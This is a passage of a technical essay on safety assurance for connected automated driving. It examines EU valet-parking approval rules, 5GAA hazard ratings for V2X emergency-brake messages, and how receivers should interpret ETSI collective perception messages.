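| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | Van | A | A | C |
| Radio link is robust and monitored | Both | QM | QM | A |
| Building detects obstacles | Building | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | Building | QM | A | C |

The table leaves out slow driving among people who walk freely, which is the closest match to a public garage. Part of the reasoning is also circular, because Pandey and colleagues explain the B rating for the van's own obstacle detection by pointing to its automatic emergency braking, which depends on that same detection. The ratings are more convincing on the general trend that the building's sensors need much stricter development once speeds rise and people can walk anywhere. The European limit of 30 km/h (19 mph) falls within the faster band.

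The building's equipment is not part of a road vehicle, and for functional safety ISO 23374-1 refers to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, instead of ISO 26262. It also refers to ISO 21448, which applies when the system fails to detect a toddler.

### European approval without a limit on numbers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the EU's first rules for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles. It already covered valet parking and allowed valet parking systems to use perception sensors in the building, but a maker could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year in the EU.

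The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March and in force since 24 March, opens the way to unlimited numbers of vehicles for valet parking alone. The Commission's reasons were that systems ready for mass production already exist, and that UN rules on steering and braking now cover cars that can be driven by a person or an ADS. The regulation still allows external perception sensors. It adds an annex of parking requirements, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h, within which the manufacturer must set a limit that suits the site and takes into account how narrow it is.

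The annex is stricter about collisions than the 2022 rules for other driverless vehicles. When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction on an ordinary street, the 2022 rules require the vehicle to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The annex requires a parking car to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or is already on its path. American carmakers called even the UN draft's less demanding rule unachievable.

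In a garage, a maker can come close to meeting the rule by having its cars drive slowly. A car that needs 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h needs only about 2 metres from 10 km/h. If a child could appear 2 metres ahead, the car has to keep to about 10 km/h. Under ISO 23374-1, a system should similarly adjust its speed when it approaches a corner hidden by a wall. A sensor beyond the corner could let the car go faster, but then the child's safety would depend on that sensor.

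### Tests with the smallest relevant object

The maker must declare the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The tests use an object of that size. In one, testers place it close to the parked car, and the car must not set off. In another, they place it on the car's path in each of these positions that exists on the site:

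- at least one car length from the parking space
- behind a curve
- at the top of a downward ramp
- on the flat just after a downward ramp
- in the middle of a parking space
- at the bottom of an upward ramp
- on the flat just after an upward ramp
- behind a curve on a ramp

The car must stop each time and continue once the object is gone. Most of the test locations are places where the car's own sensors have a poor view and where a garage owner might also have left a gap in coverage between two cameras. Other tests use objects with a plain surface, weak contrast or awkward reflections, and moving objects that come out from behind an obstruction.

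The definition is weak because it depends on what the system can detect. A maker whose system misses crawling infants could in principle declare a larger object. Other provisions make this harder. The 2022 regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in parking facilities. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require more scenarios. ISO 23374-1 more specifically includes test scenes with an infant in a parking spot, behind a curve, beside a parked car and lying partly under one.

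The tests can find a blind spot that is always there, but a maker needs many more trials to measure how often a detector fails. If a detector missed the object in 5% of encounters, and each encounter were independent, it would still pass all eight placements about two times in three (0.95⁸ = 0.66).

The regulation also requires tests of failures in the building's equipment. The car must not start a trip if the external information is not appropriate. During a trip, testers interrupt the radio signal, disconnect a sensor and cause a critical fault in the building's equipment, and the car must respond safely each time.

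### One responsible company

Under the 2026 regulation, the manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the parking requirements, even if other companies help deploy or operate the system. If Mercedes-Benz sought approval under these rules for the Stuttgart arrangement, it would be responsible for sensors that Bosch supplied in a garage that APCOA runs.

This seems to conflict with an earlier account of German law. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) refers to a catalogue of requirements that KBA published in October 2022 and concludes that the infrastructure provider, not the carmaker, would be liable if a Type 2 system caused an accident. Both positions can hold because the EU clause determines who must satisfy the approval authority, not who pays for the damage. A carmaker could therefore owe a victim nothing and still have to show the authority that its system complies.

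The carmaker has some ways to meet this responsibility. The 2022 regulation already required suitable arrangements with suppliers, such as contracts or quality management systems. The 2026 amendment extends this to any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the ADS, including service providers. A carmaker can make access to sensor records and notice of software changes a condition of using a garage, and can block driverless parking in garages whose operators do not agree. The work grows with the number of sites, and Bosch planned to equip several hundred garages.

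### Whether the rules cover accuracy

When a parking system relies on external information, the 2026 regulation requires the "availability, compatibility and security" of that information during operation. The clause does not mention accuracy. Suppose a tall van knocks a camera and turns it by three degrees. The calculated position of a person 15 metres from the camera is then wrong by about 0.8 metres. The data still arrive on time, in the right format and from an authenticated source, but a person in the car's path may appear to be standing safely between two parked cars.

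Other requirements cover such an error indirectly. The closest is the duty to avoid all collisions, which a car breaches if it hits the person, whatever the cause. The 2022 regulation also requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk, and treats missed detections and disturbances from infrastructure as hazards. The maker's safety analysis must consider poor maintenance and problems with equipment outside the vehicle, and its operating manual must describe how to check and maintain that equipment.

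One provision requires the maker to document tolerances for the angle at which sensors are installed and to notify the authority of changes. That would fit the camera example almost exactly, but the provision refers to the location of components in or on the vehicle, so it is unclear whether it applies to a camera on a pillar.

The parking annex, including its clause on external information, sets no maximum position error or miss rate. ISO 23374-1 has sections on how accurately the system must locate the car and what the building's sensors must be able to detect, but the annex does not refer to it. An authority could use the standard to judge a maker's evidence, and the result would then depend on the authority.

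Accident statistics cannot easily show that a driverless parking system is safe. The 2022 regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion for new systems. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 360 million trips of five minutes each. A maker has to rely instead on measuring how accurately the building's sensors detect and locate people, and on checking regularly that this accuracy has not changed.

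### Why public roads are harder

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) gives two reasons why valet parking should be among the first commercial uses of level 4 driving. First, a slow car can stop quickly, and a stationary car is in a safe state. Second, the developer can describe the site in geometric detail and separate it from public roads. However, car parks can be unstructured for many reasons, and a public garage still has children, trolleys and impatient drivers.

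Cars travel faster on most roads than in a garage. At 50 km/h, the same car needs about 21 metres to stop, and each second of lost communication adds another 14. Stopping is also a much weaker fallback on these roads. A stationary car in a garage may block a ramp, but on a fast road another vehicle may run into it, and on a city street it may delay an ambulance, as driverless cars in the United States have done. A vehicle that loses its link on such a road must be able to continue to a safer place using its own sensors, so its maker needs evidence that it can drive without help.

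Detailed mapping can partly carry over to public roads. A city can survey a junction and install sensors that cover all of it, much as a garage owner does. But the city cannot restrict who enters, and roadworks or a delivery lorry can change the view within minutes. The EU parking rules require a process for assessing planned changes to the site, which works only if someone controls the site and knows about the changes beforehand.

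Known equipment is the garage condition that is hardest to reproduce on public roads. The carmaker can examine a garage's sensors before its cars use them, and each car can check its compatibility with the building while it is still parked. On a public road, a car may have only a few seconds to exchange data with a partner, which may be another manufacturer's vehicle running software that changed the night before.

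## Emergency-brake messages between cars of different makers

On a motorway, a car may receive messages from any vehicle within radio range. One of the simplest V2X messages reports that the sender is braking hard. A car several places back can receive it before its driver or sensors could detect the braking, because the vehicles in between block the view. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions Report* (2021) applies the methods of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, to this warning function. 5GAA published a follow-up study in February 2025.

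In Europe, cars with V2X radio broadcast their position, speed and heading between one and ten times a second. A car that brakes hard also sends a separate message with its position, speed and a cause code, a number that identifies the type of event. The ego vehicle checks whether the braking car is ahead of it in the same lane, and if so tells its driver to brake. In a more advanced version, the ego vehicle also brakes by itself if the driver does not react in time. A human drives in both versions, so neither is an automated driving system (ADS).

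### Missing, late, false and corrupted messages

5GAA looked for hazards by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to the message. "More", for example, means a message sent when nobody is braking. The analysis assumed a busy motorway at 60 mph (97 km/h) or more, in good weather, where only some cars had V2X radio. 5GAA then rated severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) as ISO 26262 prescribes. The table shows the results for the version that only warns the driver.

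| Fault | Possible result | Ratings | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message missing | Driver brakes only on seeing the car in front brake, and hits it | S2–S3, E1–E2, C3 | QM to B |
| Message late | Same | S2–S3, E1–E2, C3 | QM to B |
| Wrong position in a genuine message | Driver brakes for an event elsewhere, and the car behind hits the ego vehicle | S2–S3, E1–E2, C3 | QM to B |
| Wrong cause code | Driver brakes hard for a less serious event, with the same result | S2, E4, C2 | B |
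| Message sent when nobody is braking | Driver brakes hard for nothing, with the same result | S2–S3, E4, C3 | C to D |

5GAA worked out only the rating for the wrong cause code in detail and marked the others as indicative.

The table has no separate row for corruption during transmission because the effect depends on which part of the message changes. A single wrong bit in the cause code could turn a traffic-jam notice, which is a common message, into an emergency-brake message. The two have almost the same fields, so the ego vehicle could not detect the error from the format. This error would fall under the wrong-cause-code hazard, at ASIL B.

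A missing or late message gets a low rating because emergency braking is rare, and without the message the driver is no worse off than in a car without V2X. A false message creates a new danger, much as ghost braking does in SMIRK. The low rating for missing or late messages assumes that the driver is watching the road. If an ADS followed other cars more closely because it expected a warning, a missing message could be as dangerous as a false one.

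The rating for a wrong position may also become too low, because it assumes that a car receives an emergency-brake message a few times a year at most. Cars will receive these messages more often as more cars send them. At exposure E4, the same fault would be rated ASIL C or D.

### When the car brakes by itself

In 5GAA's detailed calculation, three cars travel at 60 mph, 0.9 seconds (24 metres) apart. Studies of German motorways found that 41% of following cars kept a shorter gap. The partner is in front, the ego vehicle follows it, and the last car has no V2X radio. A fault makes the partner send an emergency-brake message when it is not braking.

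The ego vehicle's driver starts braking 1.5 seconds later, after 0.125 seconds of radio delay and 1.375 seconds of reaction time. The last driver takes another 1.375 seconds to react to the brake lights. Both cars slow at 4.6 metres per second squared. The last driver's reaction time is longer than the 0.9-second gap, so the last car hits the ego vehicle. If every car had the radio, all the drivers would brake at about the same time and probably avoid a collision, so the danger comes from mixing cars that have the radio with cars that don't.

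5GAA puts the impact speed at 38 km/h and rates the severity S2. That speed is correct only if the ego vehicle has already stopped. On 5GAA's own assumptions, the last car reaches it while both are still moving. The speed difference between them is then the deceleration multiplied by the second driver's delay:

4.6 m/s² × 1.375 s = 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h

S2 may still be right at this speed. If severity fell to S1, the rating for a warning would drop from B to A.

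The exposure rating is uncertain too. 5GAA multiplied the share of driving on fast roads (65%), the share of cars on those roads going above 60 mph (82%) and the share of short gaps (41%), and got 22%. It then had to multiply this by an unknown figure, apparently the share of time a car spends following another. E4 means more than 10% of operating time, so that rating is correct only if the unknown figure is above about 46%.

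Automatic braking on a false message is rated as a higher risk than a false warning because it is less controllable. Stopping from 60 mph takes nearly 6 seconds, so a driver who brakes on a false warning has time to see that the partner is not slowing down and ease off. 5GAA therefore assumed that more than 90% of drivers would avoid the harm (C2), which gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and ASIL B. A car that brakes automatically without checking the message against another source may keep braking until it stops. The driver behind can do little about this, so controllability becomes C3, which raises the total to 9 and the rating to ASIL C.

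The C2 rating rests on an assumption about driver behavior that the experiments 5GAA cites do not test. In those experiments, a leading car switched on its brake lights without slowing down, and following drivers braked in up to 55% of cases in one experiment and 84% in the other. The results show that many drivers respond to a false signal, but not how quickly they release the brake. The detailed rating covers the same fault as the table's entry for a false message, and it is lower than the table's ASIL C to D only because of C2. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021), a shorter account of the study, accordingly recommends at least ASIL B for warnings and at least ASIL C for automatic braking.

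### Why ISO 26262 fits poorly

ISO 26262 assumes that the largest system under analysis is one vehicle and that one company is responsible for its safety. 5GAA found the standard's methods usable for V2X but concluded that ISO needs to update the standard because several companies now build parts of the same braking function.

The partner's maker cannot determine the right ASIL from its own design. The partner's equipment needs ASIL B if the ego vehicle only warns its driver and ASIL C if the ego vehicle brakes, but the partner broadcasts the same message to both kinds of car. 5GAA also doubts that engineers at different companies would independently arrive at the same rating, and in its own calculation the rating depends heavily on a few assumptions. Makers may also disagree on when to send a message. One might suppress emergency-brake messages on icy roads while another always sends them.

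Each company may also expect the other to catch errors. Suppose the partner's maker relies on receiving cars to confirm the braking with radar, while the ego vehicle's maker relies on partners to send only genuine messages. Each design seems reasonable by itself, but together they have no safeguard against a false message.

Testing sender and receiver together would reveal such gaps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty sender designs and 20 receiver designs make 400 pairs, and each update to a sender would require 20 new tests. If companies test only their own half, they have to assume that the complete system will be safe on the road.

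Sending messages over a mobile phone network involves another company, the network operator. Emergency-brake messages go directly from car to car, but 5GAA also studied remote driving, in which a person in a control centre steers a vehicle over the mobile network. This kind of direct control generally needs ASIL D. Mobile operators do not develop their networks to any ASIL, and 5GAA considers it unlikely that they ever will, for technical and economic reasons.

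### Checks at both ends of an untrusted channel

IEC 61508 allows two ways of handling a communication link that carries safety messages. In a closed channel, engineers develop every part of the link to the safety standard. In an open channel, they treat the link as untrusted and build checks into the equipment at both ends. 5GAA favours the open channel because certifying a whole mobile network would be too expensive and would slow down new technology.

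The checks resemble those in ETSI's format for driverless parking: a counter, a timestamp, a sender identifier and, instead of a checksum, a digital signature that reveals altered messages. European V2X messages already contain all four, so 5GAA considers corruption between the two cars a solved problem. The receiving car's maker is still responsible for corruption that occurs inside that car after it has checked the signature.

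These checks cannot replace a missing message, and a car can detect that a message is missing only if it was scheduled to arrive. A remotely driven vehicle receives a steady stream of commands, so it can slow down or stop when the stream ends. An emergency-brake message has no schedule, so the ego vehicle cannot tell from its absence alone that one was lost. If the other car's regular position messages also stop, the ego vehicle can detect the loss of contact, but only if it has previously received messages from that car.

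As in the garage, a message can pass every check and still be wrong, for example if the partner has miscalculated its own position.

### What a sender would have to guarantee

European messages give a range around each reported position, and the standards require the true position to be within it at least 95% of the time. The standards do not specify the period over which makers should calculate the 95%. A car whose true position was outside the stated range for three minutes in a row could still comply if the calculation covered an hour. When 5GAA wrote its 2021 study, no V2X standard or law in force required the data to meet a safety level. 5GAA concluded that the V2X systems of the time could not support functions that trigger dangerous actions.

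One proposal is a mutual-trust arrangement that would let the ego vehicle determine how reliable a message is. Under one option, a certification body would issue a special security certificate only to equipment whose data meet, for example, ASIL B. The message format would stay the same. However, every message from that car would have to meet the level, so even a simple information service would have to wait until all the car's data met it.

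The other option is to attach a label, the "ASIL qualifier", to each important item in the message. When satellite reception is poor, a car could mark its position as QM and still mark its speed as ASIL B. This is more flexible, but it requires new message definitions. An ego vehicle that received a lower level than it needed could brake more gently, or only warn its driver.

Makers would still have to agree on which level each function needs. Industry-wide agreement would give the clearest result, but 5GAA found that analysing two functions took a lot of time, and there are many more. A shared database in which makers publish the levels they have assumed would take less work. 5GAA concluded that any agreement needs to cover only the sender. For example, a standard could bar the sender's designers from assuming that receivers will check the message against their own sensors. Each receiver's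 maker could then decide how far to rely on the message.

Emergency braking is an easy case for such a guarantee, because the partner reports its own deceleration, which an accelerometer can measure. If the partner reported a pedestrian instead, an ASIL would not show how often the partner's detector misses people.

### What the 2025 study added

5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) extended the concept of mutual trust to ISO 21448, so that it also covers poor data from equipment that has not failed. To trust a message, the ego vehicle's maker needs to know the message's intended use, the quality and accuracy required, and how the partner's equipment was designed, built, maintained and operated.

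According to the study, intended use matters because the maker of an adaptive cruise control sensor may accept blind spots at the sides, since the sensor is designed to measure the distance and speed of vehicles ahead. Another car that used the data for lane keeping would need to know about those blind spots. A partner should also distinguish between an area it has found empty and an area it cannot see, because confusing the two could be fatal in the parked van example.

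5GAA does not expect makers to disclose all of this. The descriptions could be far larger than the sensor data themselves, they could reveal a car's identity or a company's trade secrets, and a maker may not want to be liable for them. The study therefore divides the information by how quickly it changes:

- The authority that approves a vehicle type would check fixed properties, such as sensor capabilities and the ASIL used in development, and issue a certificate that the car sends to others.
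- The car would send a message when it leaves or re-enters the ODD of its sensors.
- Fast-changing data, such as position, would carry their own accuracy and the current condition of the equipment.

The certificate would spare makers from revealing their designs, but it depends on the certified properties staying fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a radar's range, but much less so for a learned detector that its maker retrains.

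The 2025 study also introduced a quick hazard analysis, in which engineers apply the hazards of a function they have already analysed to a similar one. 5GAA tried this on driverless parking, using the hazards of remote driving, and arrived at ASIL B. The result shows how easily the shortcut can go wrong, because the stated hazard is that the car becomes an obstacle to other vehicles, while the severity and controllability ratings are about pedestrians.

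The party that acts remains responsible. According to 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025), the short version of the study, it is therefore better for a partner with doubtful data to send them with a description of their quality than to stay silent. If the partner sent nothing, the ego vehicle could not tell whether the data were doubtful or the link was broken.

### Two channels with a shared cause of failure

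Engineers can reduce missed events by giving the ego vehicle two sources of information. 5GAA suggests adding a second radio channel on another frequency, or combining V2X with the car's own sensors. If each source misses 1 event in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same event once in a million events.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. This is an illustrative figure. The shared causes alone make both channels miss

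0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 5 events in 100,000. The remaining independent failures add slightly less than 1 in a million. The pair therefore misses about 50 times as many events as the calculation for independent channels predicts. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Even if only 0.1% of failures had a shared cause, these would account for half of the events that both channels miss.

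Several shared causes matter for vehicles:

- **Satellite positioning.** 5GAA considers it weak to check an emergency-brake message against the partner's earlier position messages, because the same positioning error could affect both. Tall buildings can also disturb reception in the partner and the ego vehicle at the same time.
- **Suppliers.** Cars of different brands may contain the same radio unit with the same software error.
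- **Obstructions.** A lorry can block the ego vehicle's radar and also weaken the radio signal, in exactly the situation where the driver most needs a warning.
- **Weather.** Fog can impair the cameras of both cars. It does not affect an accelerometer, so it matters less for emergency-brake messages than for reports of pedestrians.

The effect of a second channel also depends on how the ego vehicle combines the two. If it brakes when either channel reports an event, it misses fewer events but responds to the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses about 2 events in 1,000, because it won't brake if either channel fails to report the event.

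False alarms have the higher ASIL, which is a reason to require the message and the ego vehicle's radar to agree. ISO 26262 also lets a maker develop each source to a lower ASIL if the two are sufficiently independent. But the radar cannot confirm braking that is out of its sight, and 5GAA points out that a car that waits for its radar gives up the main advantage of V2X, early warning of such events.

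Checking the message in the partner car avoids this loss. 5GAA describes a small monitor with its own accelerometer, which confirms that the partner is braking. If the monitor checks each message before transmission, it can stop a false one, but it cannot detect errors that arise later in the radio. If it checks the transmitted signal instead, it can detect errors anywhere in the equipment, but only after one false message has gone out.

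### What standards and regulators have adopted

The checks for an untrusted channel are the only part of 5GAA's proposals already in general use. IEC 61508 describes the principle, and European V2X messages had the counters, timestamps, identifiers and signatures before 5GAA began its analysis. The messages also include the accuracy of positions, although the 95% rule has the gap described above.

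The mutual-trust proposals had not reached that stage by February 2025. 5GAA was still naming ISO, ETSI and SAE as bodies that might standardise the certificates, the ASIL information and the notices about leaving an ODD. It suggested starting with the groups responsible for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and with an ETSI group already discussing the safety of V2X data.

Certificates issued at type approval would also need regulators to take part. The 2026 United Nations regulations do not require an approval authority to certify the data a car sends to others. The European Union's parking rules leave responsibility with the receiving car's manufacturer, which works only where the manufacturer can choose its partners.

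## Lists of detected objects: the European collective perception message

The collective perception message describes other road users that the sender has detected, including pedestrians and cars without a radio, whereas an emergency-brake message describes the sender's own motion, which an accelerometer can confirm. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (TS 103 324, 2023) defines the message's content and the rules for sending it. The message is a form of late fusion because it carries descriptions of objects and no raw sensor data. This makes it easier for equipment from different makers to work together, as *Demonstrations of Cooperative Perception* (2020) notes. Partners that share neural-network features need compatible networks.

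### When an object goes into a message

Vehicles and roadside units can send the message. At intervals of 100 milliseconds to 1 second, the sender decides which of its detected objects to report.

ETSI recommends that a sending vehicle report another car when it first detects it, and again once that car has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second, changed direction by at least 4 degrees, or gone unreported for a second. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds, so a sender that checks its list every 100 milliseconds reports the car about every 0.3 seconds. The sender should report newly detected pedestrians, cyclists and animals at once, and should report all of them together once any one of them has gone unreported for half a second.

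When the radio channel is crowded, a sender that can manage several channels leaves out the objects with the lowest "value of information". ETSI suggests several ways to estimate this value, such as lowering it for objects that other stations have recently reported. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and relevance*, propose a calculation that accounts for sensor noise and find that it ranks objects more accurately than the current rules.

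These rules save radio capacity, but an object missing from the latest message may still be in the road. The message gives the total number of objects the sender is tracking, so a receiver can detect that a list is incomplete. The receiver has to store the missing objects from earlier messages and estimate where they are now.

### What the message contains

| Part | Content | When the sender includes it |
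|---|---|---|
| Sender | Reference time, position and, for a vehicle, orientation | Always |
| Sensors | Type and coverage area of each sensor | About once a second |
| Each object | Identifier, measurement time, position | Always, for every object listed |
| Further object data | Speed, acceleration, size, type, age, perception quality | Optional |
| Perception regions | Areas where the sensors work better or worse than their description suggests | When conditions change |

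A receiver has to work out which areas are free. It draws lines from a sensor past the edges of each reported object and treats the area behind the object as shadowed. It counts the rest of the sensor's coverage area as unoccupied, with the confidence the sender has stated. The sender can add up to eight perception regions to correct this estimate, for example when its radar can detect a second car behind the first.

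This provides the distinction that 5GAA asked for between an area a partner has found empty and an area it cannot see. It does not help with detection errors. If the partner's detector misses a pedestrian in plain view of its camera, the receiver calculates that the space she occupies is free.

### From a partner's report to the ego vehicle's map

The ego vehicle first estimates each reported object's current position, usually by assuming that its speed and direction have not changed since it was measured. It then converts the position into its own coordinates and looks for a match among the objects it is already tracking. If the two positions are close enough, given the uncertainty of both, it merges the two objects. Otherwise it adds a new object. Errors in matching can duplicate a pedestrian or merge two pedestrians into one.

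The table gives an error budget, based on illustrative assumptions, for a car travelling at 50 km/h, 50 metres from the partner that reports it.

| Source of error | Assumption | Effect on position |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, not corrected | 0.5 seconds old | 6.9 m along the road |
| Old data, corrected with the reported speed | Speed wrong by 1 m/s | 0.5 m along the road |
| Car brakes hard after the measurement | 7 m/s² for 0.5 seconds | 0.9 m along the road |
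| Clocks disagree | 50 milliseconds | 0.7 m along the road |
| Partner's heading | 0.6 degrees | 0.5 m sideways |
| Partner's position | 1 m | 1 m in any direction |
| Ego vehicle's position | 1 m | 1 m in any direction |

Correcting for delay removes most of the largest error, but the receiver needs the object's speed to do so, and speed is an optional field. If the message omits it, the receiver has to wait for a second report and calculate the speed from the two positions.

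The sideways errors matter most for deciding which lane the car is in. If they are independent, they combine to √(0.5² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so this error could make it appear partly in the next lane. Schiegg, Llatser and colleagues (2020) likewise explain in *Collective Perception* that the position errors of both vehicles add to the measurement error, so a partner's report is less accurate than a reading from an identical sensor on the ego vehicle.

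When a sender has combined several measurements of an object, ETSI tells it to set the measurement time to the time for which it has predicted the object's position. The receiver then cannot tell from the measurement time how long ago a sensor last recorded the object.

### What another maker's confidence means

Each position or speed in the message comes with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. If the sender classifies an object, it adds a percentage for each possible type. It can also give the object a "perception quality" from 0 to 15, which ETSI defines as an estimate of how likely the object is to exist. With the recommended settings, the formula is:

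quality = (D + C + A) / 3, rounded down

D reflects how consistently the sender has detected the object in recent measurements, C is a running average of the detector's own confidence score, and A is the time since the first detection in tenths of a second. Each has a maximum of 15.

Despite ETSI's definition, the result is not a probability. Suppose a neural network gives a reflection in a shop window a score of 0.2, and the network's maker counts that as a detection. After 1.5 seconds, D is 15, C is 3 and A is 15, so the quality is 11. A pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van and gets a score of 0.9 has a D of 15, a C of 13 and an A of 0, so her quality is 9. A receiver that acted only on objects rated 10 or higher would respond to the reflection and ignore the pedestrian.

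The formula comes from the *Technical Report on CPM Object Quality* (2021) by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of carmakers and suppliers. The consortium recognised that detection differs between makers and sensors, and wanted a simple value that would still be comparable. It concluded that receivers should compare the value with a threshold and not treat it as the main measure of an object's reliability. It tested the formula in a simulation that used an assumed confidence, varying with distance, instead of a real detector.

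A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that nine out of ten detections with a score of 0.9 are real objects. Neural networks' scores are not automatically calibrated. Detections scored 0.9 might be real 99% of the time in one maker's system and only 70% in another's, and both scores would enter the formula unchanged. ETSI calls the scores "system specific" and does not require makers to calibrate them.

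The 95% range for positions is in principle a calibration requirement, although a sender might average it over a long period, as 5GAA noted for other V2X messages. The nine tests in ETSI's *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024) do not check it, because none compares a reported object with a real one. They examine whether receivers correctly reconstruct what the sender encoded and whether senders adapt to a busy channel. In the first test, the sender may fill the fields with random values within the permitted limits.

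The security certificate shows that a station is allowed to send collective perception messages, but its field for more specific permissions holds only a version number. ETSI lets receivers decide whether to check that the content is plausible.

An ego vehicle could measure a partner's calibration by comparing the partner's reports with its own sensor data wherever both can see. However, cars regularly change their identifiers to protect privacy, and the identifiers of the objects they report change at the same time, so the ego vehicle cannot build a long record for one partner. A good record for cars in plain view is also weak evidence that reports of pedestrians half hidden behind a van are well calibrated, and the ego vehicle cannot check those reports.

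### Counting one observation twice

Suppose the ego vehicle thinks it equally likely that there is or is not a pedestrian behind a van. A partner reports one with a calibrated confidence of 90%, which makes the odds 9 to 1. If a second partner independently reports the same with 90% confidence, the ego vehicle multiplies the odds:

9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8%

But the second partner may have no view behind the van and may only be repeating what it received from the first. Both reports then come from one observation, and the correct answer is still 90%. If the ego vehicle treated them as independent, it would calculate a 1.2% chance of a false report instead of 10%. The same mistake makes positions look too precise. Averaging two independent measurements, each with an error of 1 metre, reduces the error to 0.7 metres, but averaging one measurement received twice leaves it at 1 metre.

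The usual remedy is to keep two maps. Schiegg and colleagues describe a local map that contains only what the vehicle's own sensors have detected, and a global map that also includes what it has received from other stations. The vehicle drives using the global map but builds its messages from the local one, so it never repeats another station's observation. The drawbacks are that the vehicle must maintain a second map and that warnings reach only stations within the first sender's radio range. ETSI does not require this separation and lets a sender take objects from a database that may also contain received ones.

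Senders could also include the origin of each observation so that receivers could recognise copies. This would make messages longer, and identifiers that lasted long enough to be useful would make vehicles easier to track.

A third remedy is covariance intersection, a method that lets the receiver combine two position estimates without overstating the precision of the result, however much information they share. If each estimate has an error of 1 metre, the combined error stays at 1 metre, so the receiver gains nothing from the second observation even when it is independent.

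None of these remedies reveals a shared cause of error, such as two cars whose identical detectors mistake the same poster for a person.

### How much the messages help in simulation

Schiegg and colleagues, including researchers from Bosch and Opel, tested a draft of the message in 2020. They replayed drone recordings of traffic on two stretches of German motorway and gave every simulated car six cameras with a range of 85 metres. With cameras alone, the typical car detected 78% of the vehicles around it in light traffic and 60% in dense traffic, where cars block each other's view.

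They then scored the cars' perception with a safety measure that gives extra weight to missed objects that could lead to a severe collision. With cameras alone, almost half the results in dense traffic fell into the two worst classes, which indicate a risk of serious accidents. Once more than 25% of cars had V2X radio, both roads reached the class in which only hypothetical collisions without injuries remained.

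That threshold is approximate, because the paper reports results only for equipment rates of 3%, 10%, 25% and 100%. It also applies to cars whose only sensors are cameras, and a robotaxi with lidar and radar would start with better perception. The simulation ran without the rules that limit sending on a busy channel. In dense traffic, those rules would have begun to restrict messages at about the same 25%, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit at higher rates.

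More recently, Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, used a simulation to study how often a car needs updates. A roadside server collects cars' collective perception messages, compares what each car has reported with all the information the server holds, and sends the car data on any missing object that might be on a collision course. At a merge where a building blocked the view, the researchers recorded the shortest time to closest approach that the cars' software calculated during each encounter. Without the server's messages, the median was 0.08 seconds or less at speeds from 40 to 120 km/h, and the cars detected the conflict late and braked hard, often to a full stop. With the messages, the median was about 4 to 9 seconds.

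The advantage remained when 80% of the server's messages were lost, if the server checked for conflicts five or ten times a second. With one check a second, the same loss removed most of the advantage at 100 and 120 km/h. Messages then arrived every five seconds on average, but the cars deleted data older than about one second. The cars without help did not slow down in advance for the blind merge, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit for an ADS that allows for blocked views.

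### Slowing down on an unverified report

*Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, by Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal of the German Aerospace Center, proposes a way for the ego vehicle to use such data without having to trust it. The proposal adds a "cautious state" to an ADS. When a partner reports a hazard beyond the range of the vehicle's own sensors, the vehicle brakes gently to a lower speed and avoids unnecessary lane changes. Only its own sensors can trigger an emergency stop. If they find nothing within their range, the vehicle returns to normal speed.

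In the simulation, a car travelled at 90 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, which its own sensors detected from about 75 metres away. Each row of the table gives the average of ten runs.

| Report from outside | Speed when own sensors detect the obstacle | Time to collision at that speed | Average braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 km/h | 3.1 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| Correct | 59.6 km/h | 4.5 s | 1.3 m/s² |
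| Obstacle 50 m closer than reported | 71.5 km/h | 3.7 s | 2.0 m/s² |

The times are 75 metres divided by the speed, so the simulation mainly confirms that a slower vehicle takes longer to cover that distance. The safety argument matters more. If the report is missing, the vehicle behaves exactly as it would have without V2X. If the obstacle is closer than reported, the vehicle has at least begun to slow. If there is no obstacle, the vehicle loses some time.

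Hasan and colleagues say that such a false alarm creates no risk of a rear-end collision because the braking is gentle, which is true unless the driver behind reacts slowly. When a car slows from 90 to 60 km/h and the driver behind does the same 1.375 seconds later, the reaction time 5GAA used, the gap shrinks by 8.3 × 1.375 = 11.5 metres. The cars do not touch, because 5GAA's following time of 0.9 seconds gives an initial gap of 22.5 metres. But a distracted driver who took more than 2.7 seconds to react would hit the car in front. The simulation included no other traffic and no late or lost messages. The researchers also assumed that the data came from trusted sources, which leaves out deliberately false reports.

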